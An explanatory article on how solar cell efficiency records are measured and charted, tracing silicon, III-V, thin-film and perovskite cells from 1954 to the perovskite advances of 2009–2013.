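# Perovskite solar cells and the record chart of photovoltaic efficiency

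## How solar cell efficiency is measured and recorded

A solar cell, or photovoltaic cell, converts light directly into electricity. Its efficiency is the share of the sunlight's power that it converts into electrical power. Full sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so a cell with an efficiency of 20% produces about 200 watts per square metre. Most solar panels use crystalline silicon, but laboratories have built cells from many other materials, and published records of their best efficiencies go back half a century.

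Perovskites are among the newest of these materials. In solar research, the word means a metal halide compound with the crystal pattern ABX₃, usually containing lead and iodine, that serves as the cell's light-absorbing layer. The efficiency of perovskite cells rose from 3.8% in 2009 to 28.0% in 2026, faster than that of any earlier solar material. But other technologies hold the highest efficiency of any solar cell, so the effect of perovskites on "the record" depends on which record one means. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly want to know whether a new method is likely to start behind established ones or jump ahead of them. Solar cells are a convenient case because independent laboratories check the records under common rules.

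### From light to electrical power

Sunlight consists of photons, which are packets of energy. A blue photon carries more energy than a red one, and a red photon more than an infrared one. In a semiconductor such as silicon, electrons are either held in the bonds between atoms or, at a higher energy, free to move through the crystal. The band gap is the width of the energy range in between, which no electron can occupy. It is usually measured in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 eV, gallium arsenide 1.4 eV, and the perovskites in the best single-material cells roughly 1.5 to 1.6 eV.

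A photon with more energy than the band gap can free an electron. The electron leaves behind a vacancy, called a hole, which moves through the material like a positive charge. Layers on either side of the absorber separate the charges, one letting electrons out and the other letting holes out, and current flows when a wire joins the two sides. Some electrons drop back across the gap into a hole before leaving the cell, so they add nothing to the current. Physicists call this loss recombination, and much of the work of improving a cell is reducing it.

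Laboratories compute the efficiency from electrical measurements:

Efficiency = (open-circuit voltage × short-circuit current density × fill factor) ÷ incoming light power

The open-circuit voltage is the voltage across the illuminated cell when no current flows. The short-circuit current density is the current per square centimetre when a wire without resistance joins the terminals. A cell delivers no power in either state, since power is voltage times current and one of them is zero. Its power output peaks between these two states. The fill factor is that maximum power divided by the product of the open-circuit voltage and the short-circuit current.

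For example, *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists a perovskite cell of about one square centimetre, from Soochow University and partners, with a voltage of 1.203 volts, a current density of 27.13 milliamperes per square centimetre and a fill factor of 82.3%. Multiplying these three values gives 26.9 milliwatts per square centimetre. Standard sunlight supplies 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the efficiency is 26.9%.

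The best silicon cell in the same edition reached 27.8%, producing 0.745 volts and 42.64 milliamperes per square centimetre with a fill factor of 87.5%. The perovskite cell had about 60% more voltage and the silicon cell nearly 60% more current, mostly because their band gaps differ.

### Why a single absorber has a ceiling

Photons with less energy than the band gap cannot free an electron, so they pass through the absorber or warm it. In silicon, this includes all infrared light with wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres. Photons with more energy than the gap do free an electron, but the electron passes the surplus to the crystal as heat within a tiny fraction of a second. Silicon has a band gap of 1.1 eV, so when it absorbs a blue photon of 2.8 eV, 1.7 eV is lost this way.

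A designer can reduce either loss only by increasing the other. A cell with a narrow gap absorbs more photons, which raises the current, but it keeps less energy from each one, which lowers the voltage. A wide gap has the opposite effect. Another loss remains whatever the gap. Anything that absorbs light must also emit some, so some recombination occurs even in a perfect crystal and keeps the voltage below the value of the gap. The record gallium arsenide cell, for example, produces 1.13 volts from a gap of 1.4 eV.

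In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of an ideal solar cell that absorbs every photon with energy above its band gap and loses electrons only by emitting light. In unconcentrated sunlight, this Shockley–Queisser limit is highest, at 33.7%, for a band gap of about 1.34 eV.

Silicon cells have an efficiency limit of about 29.4%, whereas an ideal material with the same band gap could reach around 33%. Silicon absorbs light weakly, so the cell needs a fairly thick layer of it. In that layer, a further kind of recombination, called Auger recombination, lowers the limit. An electron and a hole recombine and transfer their energy to another charge, which loses it as heat. The ideal calculation of 1961 does not include this process.

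### Stacking absorbers and concentrating light

The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to single-junction cells, which have one light-absorbing material. A tandem or multijunction cell stacks two or more absorbers, with the widest band gap on top. The top layer converts blue light into current at a high voltage, while redder light passes through to layers with narrower gaps. Each photon is then absorbed by a layer whose gap is closer to the photon's energy, so less of that energy becomes heat.

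In 2013 the American company Spectrolab made a cell with five absorbers, whose band gaps range from 2.17 eV down to 0.73 eV. The layers are connected in series, so their voltages add up to 4.77 volts and the same current of 9.56 milliamperes per square centimetre runs through all of them. With a fill factor of 85.2%, the efficiency is 38.8%, well above what any single absorber could reach in ordinary sunlight. Because of the series connection, the layer with the weakest current also limits the current through the others, so designers have to match the layers closely.

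LONGi (2026), a Chinese manufacturer that holds many of the recent records, gives a theoretical limit of 43% for perovskite-on-silicon cells. Adding more layers raises the limit, although each layer adds less than the one before. The limit for an infinite stack in unconcentrated sunlight is 68.7%.

Concentrating sunlight can also raise a cell's efficiency. A lens or mirror gathers sunlight from a large area onto a small cell, and engineers state the intensity in "suns", multiples of full sunlight. Ten times the light produces ten times the current, which alone would leave the efficiency unchanged, but it also crowds the freed charges together, which raises the voltage by about 0.06 volts per junction. At 61 suns, a gallium arsenide cell should gain roughly a tenth of a volt, making it 9% more efficient. The recorded gain is smaller. Green and colleagues list 29.1% for gallium arsenide in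 ordinary sunlight and 30.8% at 61 suns. These are different cells, and stronger currents lose more to electrical resistance. The second figure also has an uncertainty of 1.9 percentage points, more than the 1.7-point difference between the two records.

A lens can focus only the direct beam of the sun, not the diffuse light from the rest of the sky. By convention, the efficiency of a concentrator cell is the share of the direct beam's power that it converts to electricity. To convert such a figure into a share of all the sunlight, Green and colleagues multiply it by an estimated 0.8746. On that basis the highest efficiency on record, 47.6%, would be 41.6%.

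### The chart

Most people in the field know these records from the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, which plots the highest confirmed efficiency of each technology against time, from 1976 to the present. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Golden, Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), maintains the chart. Each technology has its own colour and symbol, and a flag at the right edge gives its current record.

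The chart's notes list five families: multijunction cells, single-junction gallium arsenide cells, crystalline silicon cells, thin-film technologies and emerging photovoltaics. These families contain about 28 subcategories. Multijunction cells made of III-V compounds have long had the highest efficiencies on the chart. These compounds are named after columns of the periodic table, and gallium arsenide is the best known. The cells are very expensive and are used mainly in space.

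To appear on the chart, a cell must be measured by an independent laboratory that the field recognises, such as NLR itself, Fraunhofer ISE in Germany, AIST in Japan or the European Commission's test centre, ESTI. The laboratory holds the cell at 25 °C under a lamp that imitates a reference spectrum of sunlight, then varies the voltage and records the current. Concentrator cells have a separate reference spectrum that includes only direct sunlight. Few laboratories do this skilled work. Fraunhofer ISE's calibration laboratory has measured cells since 1986, and the institute's *152 Solar Records Measured in 40 Years* (2026) reports 152 record results among the thousands of cells and modules measured there.

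The categories are partly a matter of judgement, and they have changed. In May 2024, the laboratory merged all III-V concentrator cells into one line and added a "Hybrid Tandems" category for stacks of two different kinds of material (Dreves, 2024, *Popular NREL Cell Efficiency Chart Now Better Presents Tandem Photovoltaics*). Perovskite on silicon moved there from emerging photovoltaics, as did perovskite on CIGS, a thin-film material of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. Stacks made only of perovskites stayed among the emerging technologies, in a new subcategory. Perovskites therefore now appear in two families, and anyone who follows only the single-junction perovskite line will miss the most efficient devices that contain perovskite.

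The chart is less suitable as a source of exact historical numbers. NLR publishes the data behind it but warns that points without attached data in the *Interactive Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* may be inaccurate.

### The Solar Cell Efficiency Tables

The other standard reference is the Solar Cell Efficiency Tables, which Martin Green of the University of New South Wales and colleagues from several of the test laboratories have published twice a year since January 1993. The tables appeared in *Progress in Photovoltaics* for most of that time and now appear in *Joule* each January and July. They became free to read with Version 68, in the July 2026 issue, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*.

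The tables contain more detail than the chart, including each cell's voltage, current, fill factor, area and uncertainty, and a fuller account of their rules. The most important rule is that a cell must have an area of at least 1 square centimetre to hold the record of its class in ordinary sunlight. Very small cells have an advantage, because the current travels only a short way through the contacts and a small area is easier to make without defects. The compilers admit smaller cells, down to about 0.05 square centimetres, if they work under concentrated light or qualify as "notable exceptions", which are results that the compilers find interesting although they do not meet the requirements for a class record. The list of exceptions has room for about a dozen single-junction cells, and the compilers vote on which to include.

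Under this rule, the perovskite class record in the 2025 edition was the 26.9% cell of the worked example. A cell a tenth of that size reached 27.3% but was listed among the notable exceptions. The 28.0% result of 2026 comes from a cell of the minimum size, 0.05 square centimetres. The silicon record cell in the same edition is more than 2,500 times larger, according to pv magazine.

Measured efficiency also depends on which area is counted. The tables include results based on a cell's total area or on the part left exposed by a mask with a simple opening. They exclude results based on "active area", which omits the parts of the surface that generate no current. Masking the edges of a silicon cell raises its measured efficiency slightly, because the edges lose more electrons than the middle. Version 68 lists a masked LONGi silicon cell at 28.1% and a different, unmasked one at 27.8%. Green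 told pv magazine that the masked figure allows a fairer comparison with other technologies, where masks are routine, and that the unmasked figure is more sensible for comparing silicon cells with each other.

### Four record lines

"The record" can mean at least four things. The overall record is the highest certified efficiency of any solar technology at a given date. A certified efficiency is one that a recognised test laboratory has confirmed under standard conditions. The overall record has two versions, one that includes results under concentrated sunlight and one that does not. The single-junction record covers cells with one absorber of any material, and the silicon record covers cells whose only absorber is silicon, both without concentration.

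| Record line | Latest value | Measured or announced | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, with concentration | 47.6% | May 2022 | Fraunhofer ISE, four-junction III-V cell at 665 suns |
| Overall, without concentration | 39.5% | September 2021 | NREL, three-junction III-V cell |
| Single-junction | 29.1% | October 2018 | Alta Devices, gallium arsenide |
| Silicon | 28.29% | September 2026 | LONGi, silicon with all contacts on the rear |

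The values for III-V cells come from Green and colleagues (2025). The silicon value, 28.29%, is more recent. Bellini (2026) reports in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* that the German institute ISFH confirmed it. It was LONGi's third silicon record of the year, after 28.04% and 28.13%. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *28.29%！隆基晶硅电池效率再破世界纪录* (2026), puts it at 96.2% of the theoretical limit, which is about 1.1 percentage points higher.

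The steps between these silicon records are small compared with the measurement uncertainty. LONGi's 27.8% cell of 2025 has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, and the 2026 records rose by 0.09 and 0.16 points. Comparisons between similar cells at the same laboratory are more precise than the stated uncertainty suggests, because the measurements share many of the same errors. Even so, a single small step is weak evidence of improvement, and the trend over several years is more reliable.

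The overall line without concentration depends on the minimum cell area chosen. NREL's 39.5% cell measures only 0.242 square centimetres and is listed in the tables as a notable exception. With a strict minimum of 1 square centimetre, the record would be Spectrolab's 38.8%, which was already twelve years old in the 2025 edition. The line here uses the higher value. Both overall records come from institutes that tested their own cells. The rules permit this because Fraunhofer ISE and NREL are recognised test centres, but the tables mark such results as not measured at an external laboratory.

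Mixing results from concentrated and ordinary light would also distort the silicon line. A silicon cell reached 27.6% at 92 suns in 2004, but silicon cells in ordinary sunlight did not pass that level until around the start of 2025.

Perovskite cells hold none of the four records. On their own, they are slightly less efficient than silicon cells. The best perovskite-silicon tandem, at 35.5% in July 2026, is more efficient than any single-junction cell but less efficient than the best III-V stack.

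### What the records leave out

A solar cell's usefulness depends on more than its efficiency. Neither the chart nor the tables include cost, and ranking the technologies by cost would give a very different order. The III-V cells at the top of the chart are too expensive for ordinary panels, while silicon, well below them, supplies most of the market.

The records are also of little use for judging production. A champion cell may be the best of many attempts, while a factory has to make large panels, or modules, of consistent quality. Even mature technologies lose some efficiency between cell and module. In Version 68, LONGi's best silicon module, with an area of 1.9 square metres, is 26.4% efficient, compared with 28.1% for its best silicon cell. The tables list modules separately, and NLR keeps a separate chart for them.

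Lifetime is a more serious omission for perovskites. A certificate describes a cell on the day of the test, but rooftop panels have to work for decades. Footnotes in the tables describe the perovskite results as "initial performance" or say that their stability was not investigated. Some older thin-film entries had to meet a harder test. Amorphous silicon cells, which lose efficiency when first exposed to light, spent 1,000 hours in full sunlight at 50 °C before they were measured. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2026), an annual survey by Forberich, Brabec and colleagues, helps researchers compare durability by tracking the energy that cells yield during stability tests alongside their efficiency.

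Finally, many cells never appear on the chart. Each line joins record highs, so it never falls, and it leaves out cells that fell short of the record. The chart also omits cells that are too inefficient to be worth certifying, or that degrade before a test laboratory can measure them. New materials often start out this way, as perovskite did at 3.8%. A technology's line can therefore start some years after its first cells were made, and at a much higher efficiency than theirs.

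## 1954 to 2008: how the record rose before perovskites

The chart begins in 1976, two decades after the first useful solar cell. In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson of Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell with an efficiency of about 6%, according to TU Delft's *A Little History of Solar Cells*. The U.S. Department of Energy gives 4% for Bell's first cell and 11% for a later one. No independent laboratory certified cells at the time, so figures from the 1950s and 1960s are approximate. The earliest silicon cell, reported in 1941, converted less than 1% of the light, according to *The path to 25% silicon solar cell efficiency* (Green, 2009).

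Between 1954 and 2008, silicon, gallium arsenide and III-V tandems held the overall record in turn. These were the main steps in ordinary sunlight:

| Year | Absorber | Maker | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Silicon | Bell Laboratories | about 6% |
| Early 1960s | Silicon | Bell Laboratories and spin-off companies | about 14% |
| 1972 | Gallium arsenide | IBM | over 20% |
| 1977 | Gallium arsenide | IBM | about 22% |
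| 1985 | Gallium arsenide | John Fan's group | 23% |
| 1989 | Aluminium gallium arsenide on gallium arsenide | Varian | 27.6% |
| 1994 | Gallium indium phosphide on gallium arsenide | NREL | 29.5% |
| 1996 | Gallium indium phosphide on gallium arsenide | Japan Energy | 30.3% |
| 2003 | The same pair on germanium | Spectrolab | 32.0% |
| 2007 | The same pair with indium gallium arsenide | NREL | 33.8% |

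### Silicon

Early silicon cells were used mainly on satellites. Their efficiency reached about 14% in the early 1960s and then hardly changed for a decade (Green, 2015, *Forty Years of Photovoltaic Research at UNSW*). COMSAT, an American satellite communications company, then raised it by borrowing methods from microelectronics.

Green, in *Evolution of High Efficiency Silicon Solar Cell Design*, lists the changes behind COMSAT's "violet" cell of 1972. Earlier cells had so many added impurities near the top that charges freed there by blue light recombined at once. COMSAT added fewer impurities to this "dead layer" and recovered the lost current. It also made the metal contacts finer and added a region at the back that keeps electrons away from the rear contact. The "black" cell of 1974 had a textured surface, which reflects less light, and reached an efficiency of about 17%. Similar changes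 raised the efficiency of silicon cells in the sunlight of space from 12% to about 15%, according to *Space Solar Power Review* (1989).

The next gains came from surface passivation. Atoms at the surface of a crystal lack neighbours on one side, and their unfinished bonds trap electrons and holes, which then recombine. A thin layer of silicon oxide completes most of these bonds. Metal contacts cause a similar loss, so Green's group at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) let the metal touch the silicon only through small holes in the oxide.

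The open-circuit voltage shows how well this worked. The group reached 618 millivolts in 1976 and 651 in 1983, and PVEducation lists 706 millivolts for the group's 25% cell. By Green's rule of thumb, cell quality doubles with every 20 millivolts, meaning recombination halves. The total gain of 88 millivolts therefore corresponds to roughly a twentyfold reduction in recombination, yet it raised the voltage by only 14%. Good cells improve slowly partly because each further 20 millivolts requires halving recombination again.

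UNSW's silicon cells passed 18% efficiency in 1983 and 20% in 1985, a level others had proposed as silicon's practical limit. The group then passivated the rear surface as it had the front. The resulting design, PERC (passivated emitter and rear cell), reached 22.8% in 1989 and, with refinements, 24.7% in 1999.

In 2008 the record rose to 25.0% without a new cell. UNSW's *Magic solar milestone reached* (2008) attributes the 0.3-point increase to a revision of the international measurement standard. The spreadsheet behind the chart, which NREL released in 2022 (Kopidakis, 2022, *Full Record of PV Cell Efficiency Data Now Publicly Available*), includes corrections for this change. NREL's *Solar Cell Efficiency Table Guide* explains that where the compilers had not already updated an old result, they multiplied silicon and CIGS efficiencies by 1.01 and cadmium telluride efficiencies by 1.02.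 Some revisions lowered efficiencies instead, and a UNSW cell once certified at above 19% counts as 18.4% by present standards.

### Gallium arsenide

The first gallium arsenide cells, made in the 1950s, were only 3.2% to 5.3% efficient, although the material's band gap is close to ideal. The surface was again the weakness. Gallium arsenide absorbs sunlight within a few micrometres, so most charges are freed near the surface, and a bare surface destroys them very quickly.

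In 1972 Jerry Woodall and Harold Hovel of IBM covered the absorber with a thin window of aluminium gallium arsenide. The window lets most light through, and its crystal is continuous with the absorber's, which leaves few unfinished bonds at the boundary. Efficiency rose above 20%, at least three points more than the best silicon cell of 1974, though the comparison is rough because laboratories did not yet share a reference spectrum. Fan's group later placed the absorber between two such layers and reached 23%.

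Yamaguchi, in *High-Efficiency GaAs-Based Solar Cells*, traces these gains through the external radiative efficiency (ERE), the share of recombination that produces light leaving the cell. An ideal cell would have an ERE of 1. Any lower value costs voltage:

Voltage loss = (kT/q) × ln(1/ERE)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature, kT/q is about 0.026 volts. By this formula, the rise in ERE from about 10⁻⁸% in the first cells to 0.05% in 1972 recovered 0.4 volts, and the rise to 1.4% by 1985 recovered another 0.09 volts.

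Progress then slowed. Yamaguchi fits the records with a curve in which the efficiency in year t is 30.5% × [1 − exp((1953 − t)/20)]. The gap to a practical limit of 30.5% shrinks by 63% every twenty years, so each decade adds less than the one before. Although fitted in hindsight, the curve gives 28.6% for 2008, 2.5 points above the 26.1% of the best cell at the time, from Radboud University in the Netherlands.

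### III-V tandems take the top line

Researchers proposed stacking absorbers as early as 1955, but building a stack meant growing one good crystal on top of another. If the atoms in the two crystals are spaced differently, some rows of atoms have no matching row across the boundary, and the resulting defects, called dislocations, cause recombination. Yamaguchi gives a formula for gallium indium phosphide on gallium arsenide, in which the recombination speed at the boundary, in centimetres per second, is 1.5 × 10⁸ times the relative difference in spacing. A mismatch of one part in a thousand gives 150,000 centimetres per second, at least thirty times the speed at a good boundary between these materials.

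Designers therefore looked for lattice-matched pairs of materials, whose atomic spacings agree. They also needed a tunnel junction between the absorbers, a very thin, heavily doped link that passes current while losing little voltage.

Aluminium gallium arsenide on gallium arsenide was the obvious first pair of materials for a two-junction cell. An early version from 1982 had an efficiency of 15.1%, when single-junction gallium arsenide cells had already reached about 22%. Another laboratory reached 20.2% in 1987, and Varian's 1989 cell took the record with 27.6%.

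For the old technology, *Research Opportunities in Crystalline III-V Photovoltaics* (Coutts and Lundstrom, 1993) lists efficiencies of 24.8% for a gallium arsenide cell with the usual window and 25.7% for one with a gallium indium phosphide window. Tandems were thus 2.8 percentage points ahead of the first cell and 1.9 points ahead of the second.

The first pair soon proved hard to improve because oxygen contaminates the aluminium compound during growth and creates defects. NREL replaced that compound with gallium indium phosphide, which is less sensitive to oxygen. Early cells with the new material reached 27.3%, slightly less than Varian's, but Coutts and Lundstrom thought more than 30% was achievable. NREL then reached 29.5%, which Bertness, Friedman and colleagues (1994) reported in *High-efficiency GaInP/GaAs tandem solar cells*. A companion paper, *29.5%-Efficient GaInP/GaAs Tandem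 Solar Cells* (1994), names the design of the metal grid and the passivation of both absorbers as the key areas. Japan Energy passed 30% two years later.

The third junction came about partly by luck. Manufacturers had switched to germanium as the base crystal because it was stronger and cheaper than gallium arsenide. According to Yamaguchi, Dimroth and colleagues in *Multi-Junction Solar Cells Paving the Way for Super High-Efficiency*, atoms diffusing into the germanium formed an additional junction, which raised the voltage slightly at little extra cost. These triple-junction cells became the standard in space. For its 33.8% cell, NREL replaced the germanium junction with indium gallium arsenide, which has a better band gap but an atomic spacing that doesn't match that of the other junctions. NREL grew this layer last, above buffer layers whose spacing changes in small steps, so that few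 dislocations reached the absorbers.

Under concentrated light, the margin by which multijunction cells overtook single-junction cells depends on which devices are counted. In 1989 Boeing placed a gallium arsenide cell on top of a separate gallium antimonide cell and reached a certified 32.6% at 100 suns, about 3.5 percentage points above concentrated gallium arsenide alone. NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026) includes only two-terminal monolithic cells, which are grown as one piece, in its III-V multijunction lines. Under that rule, the lead was about one point in 1994, when an NREL tandem reached 30.2% at 140 to 180 suns. Spectrolab passed 40% in 2006, and NREL reached 40.8% at 326 suns in 2008.

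### The pace of the four record lines

The history divides conveniently at 1989, because tandems had just taken the lead. All four lines start from the Bell Laboratories cell.

| Record line | 1954 | 1989 | 2008 | Points per year, 1954–1989 | Points per year, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, with concentration | 6% | 32.6% | 40.8% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Overall, without concentration | 6% | 27.6% | 33.8% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
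| Single-junction | 6% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Silicon | 6% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The single-junction record almost stopped rising after 1989. Cells with additional absorbers kept the overall record rising, at about half its earlier pace. Over the chart's period, from IBM's 22% in 1977 to 2008, the overall record without concentrated sunlight rose by just under 0.4 percentage points per year.

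The rate for concentrated light is the least certain. It is as low as 0.43 points per year only because the table includes Boeing's two-piece stack. For monolithic cells alone, the record rose from 30.2% in 1994 to 40.8% in 2008, or 0.76 points per year.

These averages also don't show the long pauses. Silicon cells gained about eight percentage points of efficiency in the first seven or eight years after 1954, then very little until 1972. The silicon record did not rise between 1999 and 2014, when Panasonic reached 25.6%.

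### The low-cost families

Through the 1980s and 1990s, most of the industry believed that silicon wafers used too much material to become really cheap, according to Green's history of the UNSW group. Thin-film cells need only a few micrometres of absorber, deposited on glass or another support. Dye-sensitised and organic cells were expected to be even easier to make. None of these types of cell held the overall record.

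| Family | Early result | Best by 2008 | Average points per year to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amorphous silicon | 2.4% (1976) | about 12% | 0.3 |
| Cadmium telluride | about 6% (1972) | 16.7% | 0.3 |
| CIGS | about 5% (1976) | 19.9% | 0.5 |
| Dye-sensitised | about 7% (1991) | 11.1% | 0.2 |
| Organic | about 1% (1986) | 5% to 6% | 0.2 |

Amorphous silicon improved fastest at first. The American company RCA raised its efficiency from 2.4% in 1976 to 10% in 1982. The atoms in amorphous silicon don't form a regular crystal, which leaves many unfinished bonds that hydrogen has to fill. Light creates new defects, so cells lose part of their efficiency during their first weeks in the sun. Stacking two or three layers helped, but the record for efficiency after this initial loss reached only about 12%.

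Cadmium telluride has nearly the same band gap as gallium arsenide, but its cells produced a much lower voltage. NREL's record cell of 2001 produced about 0.85 volts, compared with more than 1 volt for good gallium arsenide cells. Charges recombined too quickly inside the film's many small crystals and at the boundaries between them. The cadmium telluride efficiency record then did not change for the rest of the decade.

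CIGS was the most efficient of the thin-film materials. The first cells contained no gallium, and adding it widened the band gap and raised the voltage. Researchers also found that sodium seeping in from the glass improved the film, and NREL learned to deposit the elements in three stages, which gave larger crystals. By 2008, after more than thirty years of work on the material, NREL's best cell was close to 20% efficient.

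In a dye-sensitised cell, a dye absorbs a photon and passes an electron to titanium dioxide. A liquid containing iodine then returns an electron to the dye, a step that wastes several tenths of a volt. The breakthrough came in 1991, when Brian O'Regan and Michael Grätzel of EPFL in Lausanne reported a cell with dye coated on a porous film of titanium dioxide particles. A single layer of dye on a flat surface absorbs very little light, but the film's internal surface was hundreds of times larger than the area it covered. Efficiency rose from about 7% to 10% within a few years, but gained only about one more percentage point by 2008.

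In organic cells, light produces a bound electron and hole, which separate only at a boundary between two materials. Most pairs recombine before reaching the boundary unless it is within about ten nanometres. Ching Tang of Kodak made a two-layer cell with an efficiency of about 1% in 1986. Later researchers blended the two materials so that a boundary was always near. Efficiency stalled at around 3% before three groups reported more than 5% in 2005, according to Laser Focus World's *Research targets more-efficient photovoltaics*.

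### What the chart suggested in 2008

In 2008 the chart gave little reason to expect high efficiency from a new low-cost material. No family of low-cost materials had passed 20%, and the best was five percentage points behind silicon and fourteen behind the III-V stacks. In 2005 the U.S. Climate Change Technology Program's *Technology Options for the Near and Long Term* put the best cells of the newer low-cost technologies at 12% to 19% and their commercial modules at 6% to 11%. Modules lagged partly because a thin-film module is a single device about a square metre in size, so even an occasional defect could ruin it, as the American Physical Society (APS) explained.

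The commercial outlook for thin-film cells was brighter. A shortage of purified silicon had driven up the price of ordinary cells, and in February 2008 about a dozen thin-film companies had products on the market. They competed on cost, which did not require beating silicon's efficiency in the laboratory.

A new material that started at 4% and improved at the long-run pace of CIGS would have reached about 9% after ten years and 25% after roughly 45. At amorphous silicon's early pace, it would have reached about 17% in ten years, but amorphous silicon kept up that pace for only six.

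The first type of III-V tandem climbed faster, gaining more than 12 percentage points between 1982 and 1989 and reaching the top of the chart. But its builders were stacking a well-understood absorber with a close chemical relative, using growth methods that laboratories had refined for years. A cheap material that nobody had yet made into a good cell would have lacked these advantages.

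## 2009 to 2019: perovskite cells rise from 4 to 25 percent

Chemists had known of lead halide perovskites for decades. They made the first caesium lead halides at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1978 Dieter Weber replaced the caesium with methylammonium, a small organic ion, and noted that the iodide was black, which means it absorbs light of every visible colour. His compounds attracted no immediate attention as electronic materials, according to *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (Lee, Maeng and colleagues, 2026). Nobody reported a solar cell made with methylammonium lead iodide until about thirty years later.

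In the crystal pattern ABX₃, six halogen atoms (X) form an octahedron around each lead atom (B). The octahedra share corners to form a three-dimensional framework, and the A ions, such as methylammonium or caesium, fill the gaps. Electrons and holes travel through the framework, while the A ions mainly hold it open.

### Perovskite as a dye, 2009 to 2011

Tsutomu Miyasaka's group at Toin University of Yokohama worked on standard dye-sensitised cells, which contain porous titanium dioxide and a liquid with iodine in it. Akihiro Kojima, Miyasaka and colleagues replaced the dye with tiny perovskite crystals. Their first cells used a bromide perovskite and had an efficiency of 2.2%, according to *Advances in Perovskite Solar Cells*. In 2009 they reported 3.8% with an iodide perovskite and 3.1% with the bromide, in cells of about 0.25 square centimetres. The bromide cell had the higher voltage,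 0.96 volts compared with 0.61. But the bromide's band gap is so wide that it absorbs little beyond blue and green light, and the iodide cell produced twice the current.

The group made the crystals by spin coating, in which a solution of the ingredients spreads over a rotating plate and the perovskite crystallises as the solvent evaporates. Park (2016), in *Methodologies for high efficiency perovskite solar cells*, explains that the Japanese group's solution, at 8% by weight, was too dilute to cover the titanium dioxide. Nam-Gyu Park's group at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea raised the concentration to 40% and reached 6.5% efficiency in 2011. The coated film absorbed light about ten times as strongly as one carrying a standard ruthenium dye.

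Neither cell lasted, because perovskite is a salt and the polar liquid dissolved it. *Advances in Perovskite Solar Cells* reports that the cells lost 80% of their efficiency within ten minutes. It also mentions that a chemical reaction may have added to the measured power, as in a battery, in which case the true efficiencies were even lower. In 2011 perovskite cells were a little over half as efficient as the best dye-sensitised cells and far less durable, so there was little sign of the gains that would follow.

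### Solid cells, 2012

Since 1998, some dye-cell researchers had used spiro-MeOTAD, an organic solid that carries holes, in place of the liquid electrolyte. Park's group and Michael Grätzel's group at EPFL filled the pores of a perovskite-coated film with it. Kim, Lee and colleagues reported an efficiency of 9.7% in *Lead Iodide Perovskite Sensitized All-Solid-State Submicron Thin Film Mesoscopic Solar Cell* (2012), with a voltage of 0.888 volts, a current density of 17.6 milliamperes per square centimetre and a fill factor of 62%. Earlier solid dye-sensitised cells had reached 7.2%, or 8.5% when the dye was paired with a tin-based semiconductor.

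The group also stored unsealed cells in air at room temperature for more than 500 hours. Their efficiency rose by about 14% of its initial value in the first 200 hours and then held steady. The test showed that the perovskite no longer dissolved, but not that a cell could work for 500 hours in sunlight.

In the paper, thickening the porous titanium dioxide film from 0.6 to 1.4 micrometres barely changed the current but lowered the voltage, because the larger surface gave electrons and holes more places to recombine. This hinted that the titanium dioxide was less useful than researchers had assumed.

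Henry Snaith's group at Oxford tested the role of the titanium dioxide directly. Snaith, a former postdoctoral researcher with Grätzel, said in an interview with Xia and Hu (2025), in *Light People*, that he had expected 1% or 2% efficiency from perovskite in a solid dye cell. The first batch exceeded 6%. Charge also left the perovskite cells faster than it left dye cells, which made him wonder whether the perovskite itself was carrying the electrons.

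To find out whether the cells needed titanium dioxide to carry electrons, the group built a batch of 32 cells with porous titanium dioxide and two reference cells with porous aluminium oxide, an insulator that electrons cannot enter. The reference cells should have failed if titanium dioxide was necessary, but they reached 10% efficiency, compared with 7.2% for the best of the other 32, and their voltage was about 1.1 volts instead of 0.8. Electrons lose energy when they drop into titanium dioxide, but in the aluminium oxide cells they stayed in the perovskite at their higher energy. Two cells are a small sample, but silicon oxide and zirconium oxide gave similar results. *Efficient hybrid solar cells based on meso-superstructured organometal halide perovskites* reported an efficiency of 10.9% for the published version of the cell.

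Other results from the same year fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues had flashed a laser at perovskite on both oxides and found no sign that electrons moved into the titanium dioxide within a nanosecond. Another group left out the hole-carrying layer and still reached 7.3% efficiency, as *Organic/Inorganic Metal Halide Perovskite Optoelectronic Devices beyond Solar Cells* recounts. Unlike dyes, perovskite could evidently absorb light and also transport both electrons and holes.

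### Better films, 2013

The next obstacle was making a uniform perovskite film. When researchers deposited all the ingredients from one solution, the crystals came out in many sizes, and cells made by the same recipe varied widely. In *Sequential deposition as a route to high-performance perovskite-sensitized solar cells*, Burschka, Pellet and colleagues deposited the ingredients in two steps. They filled the pores of a titanium dioxide film with lead iodide, then dipped the film for 20 seconds in a solution of methylammonium iodide, which immediately turned it from yellow to dark brown.

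The pores made this possible by limiting the lead iodide crystals to about 22 nanometres, small enough for methylammonium to reach the middle within seconds. On flat glass, where the crystals grew to between 50 and 200 nanometres, much of the lead iodide had not reacted after 45 minutes.

A batch of ten cells averaged 12.0%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. After small changes to the recipe, the best cell reached 15.0%, measured through a mask with an opening of 0.285 square centimetres. An accredited laboratory tested another of the better cells and certified it at 14.14%. The group also ran a sealed cell at maximum power for 500 hours at 45 °C, under light about as strong as full sun. The cell kept more than 80% of its initial efficiency. This was a much harder test than storage, though 500 hours of full sun is only three or four months' worth in a sunny place.

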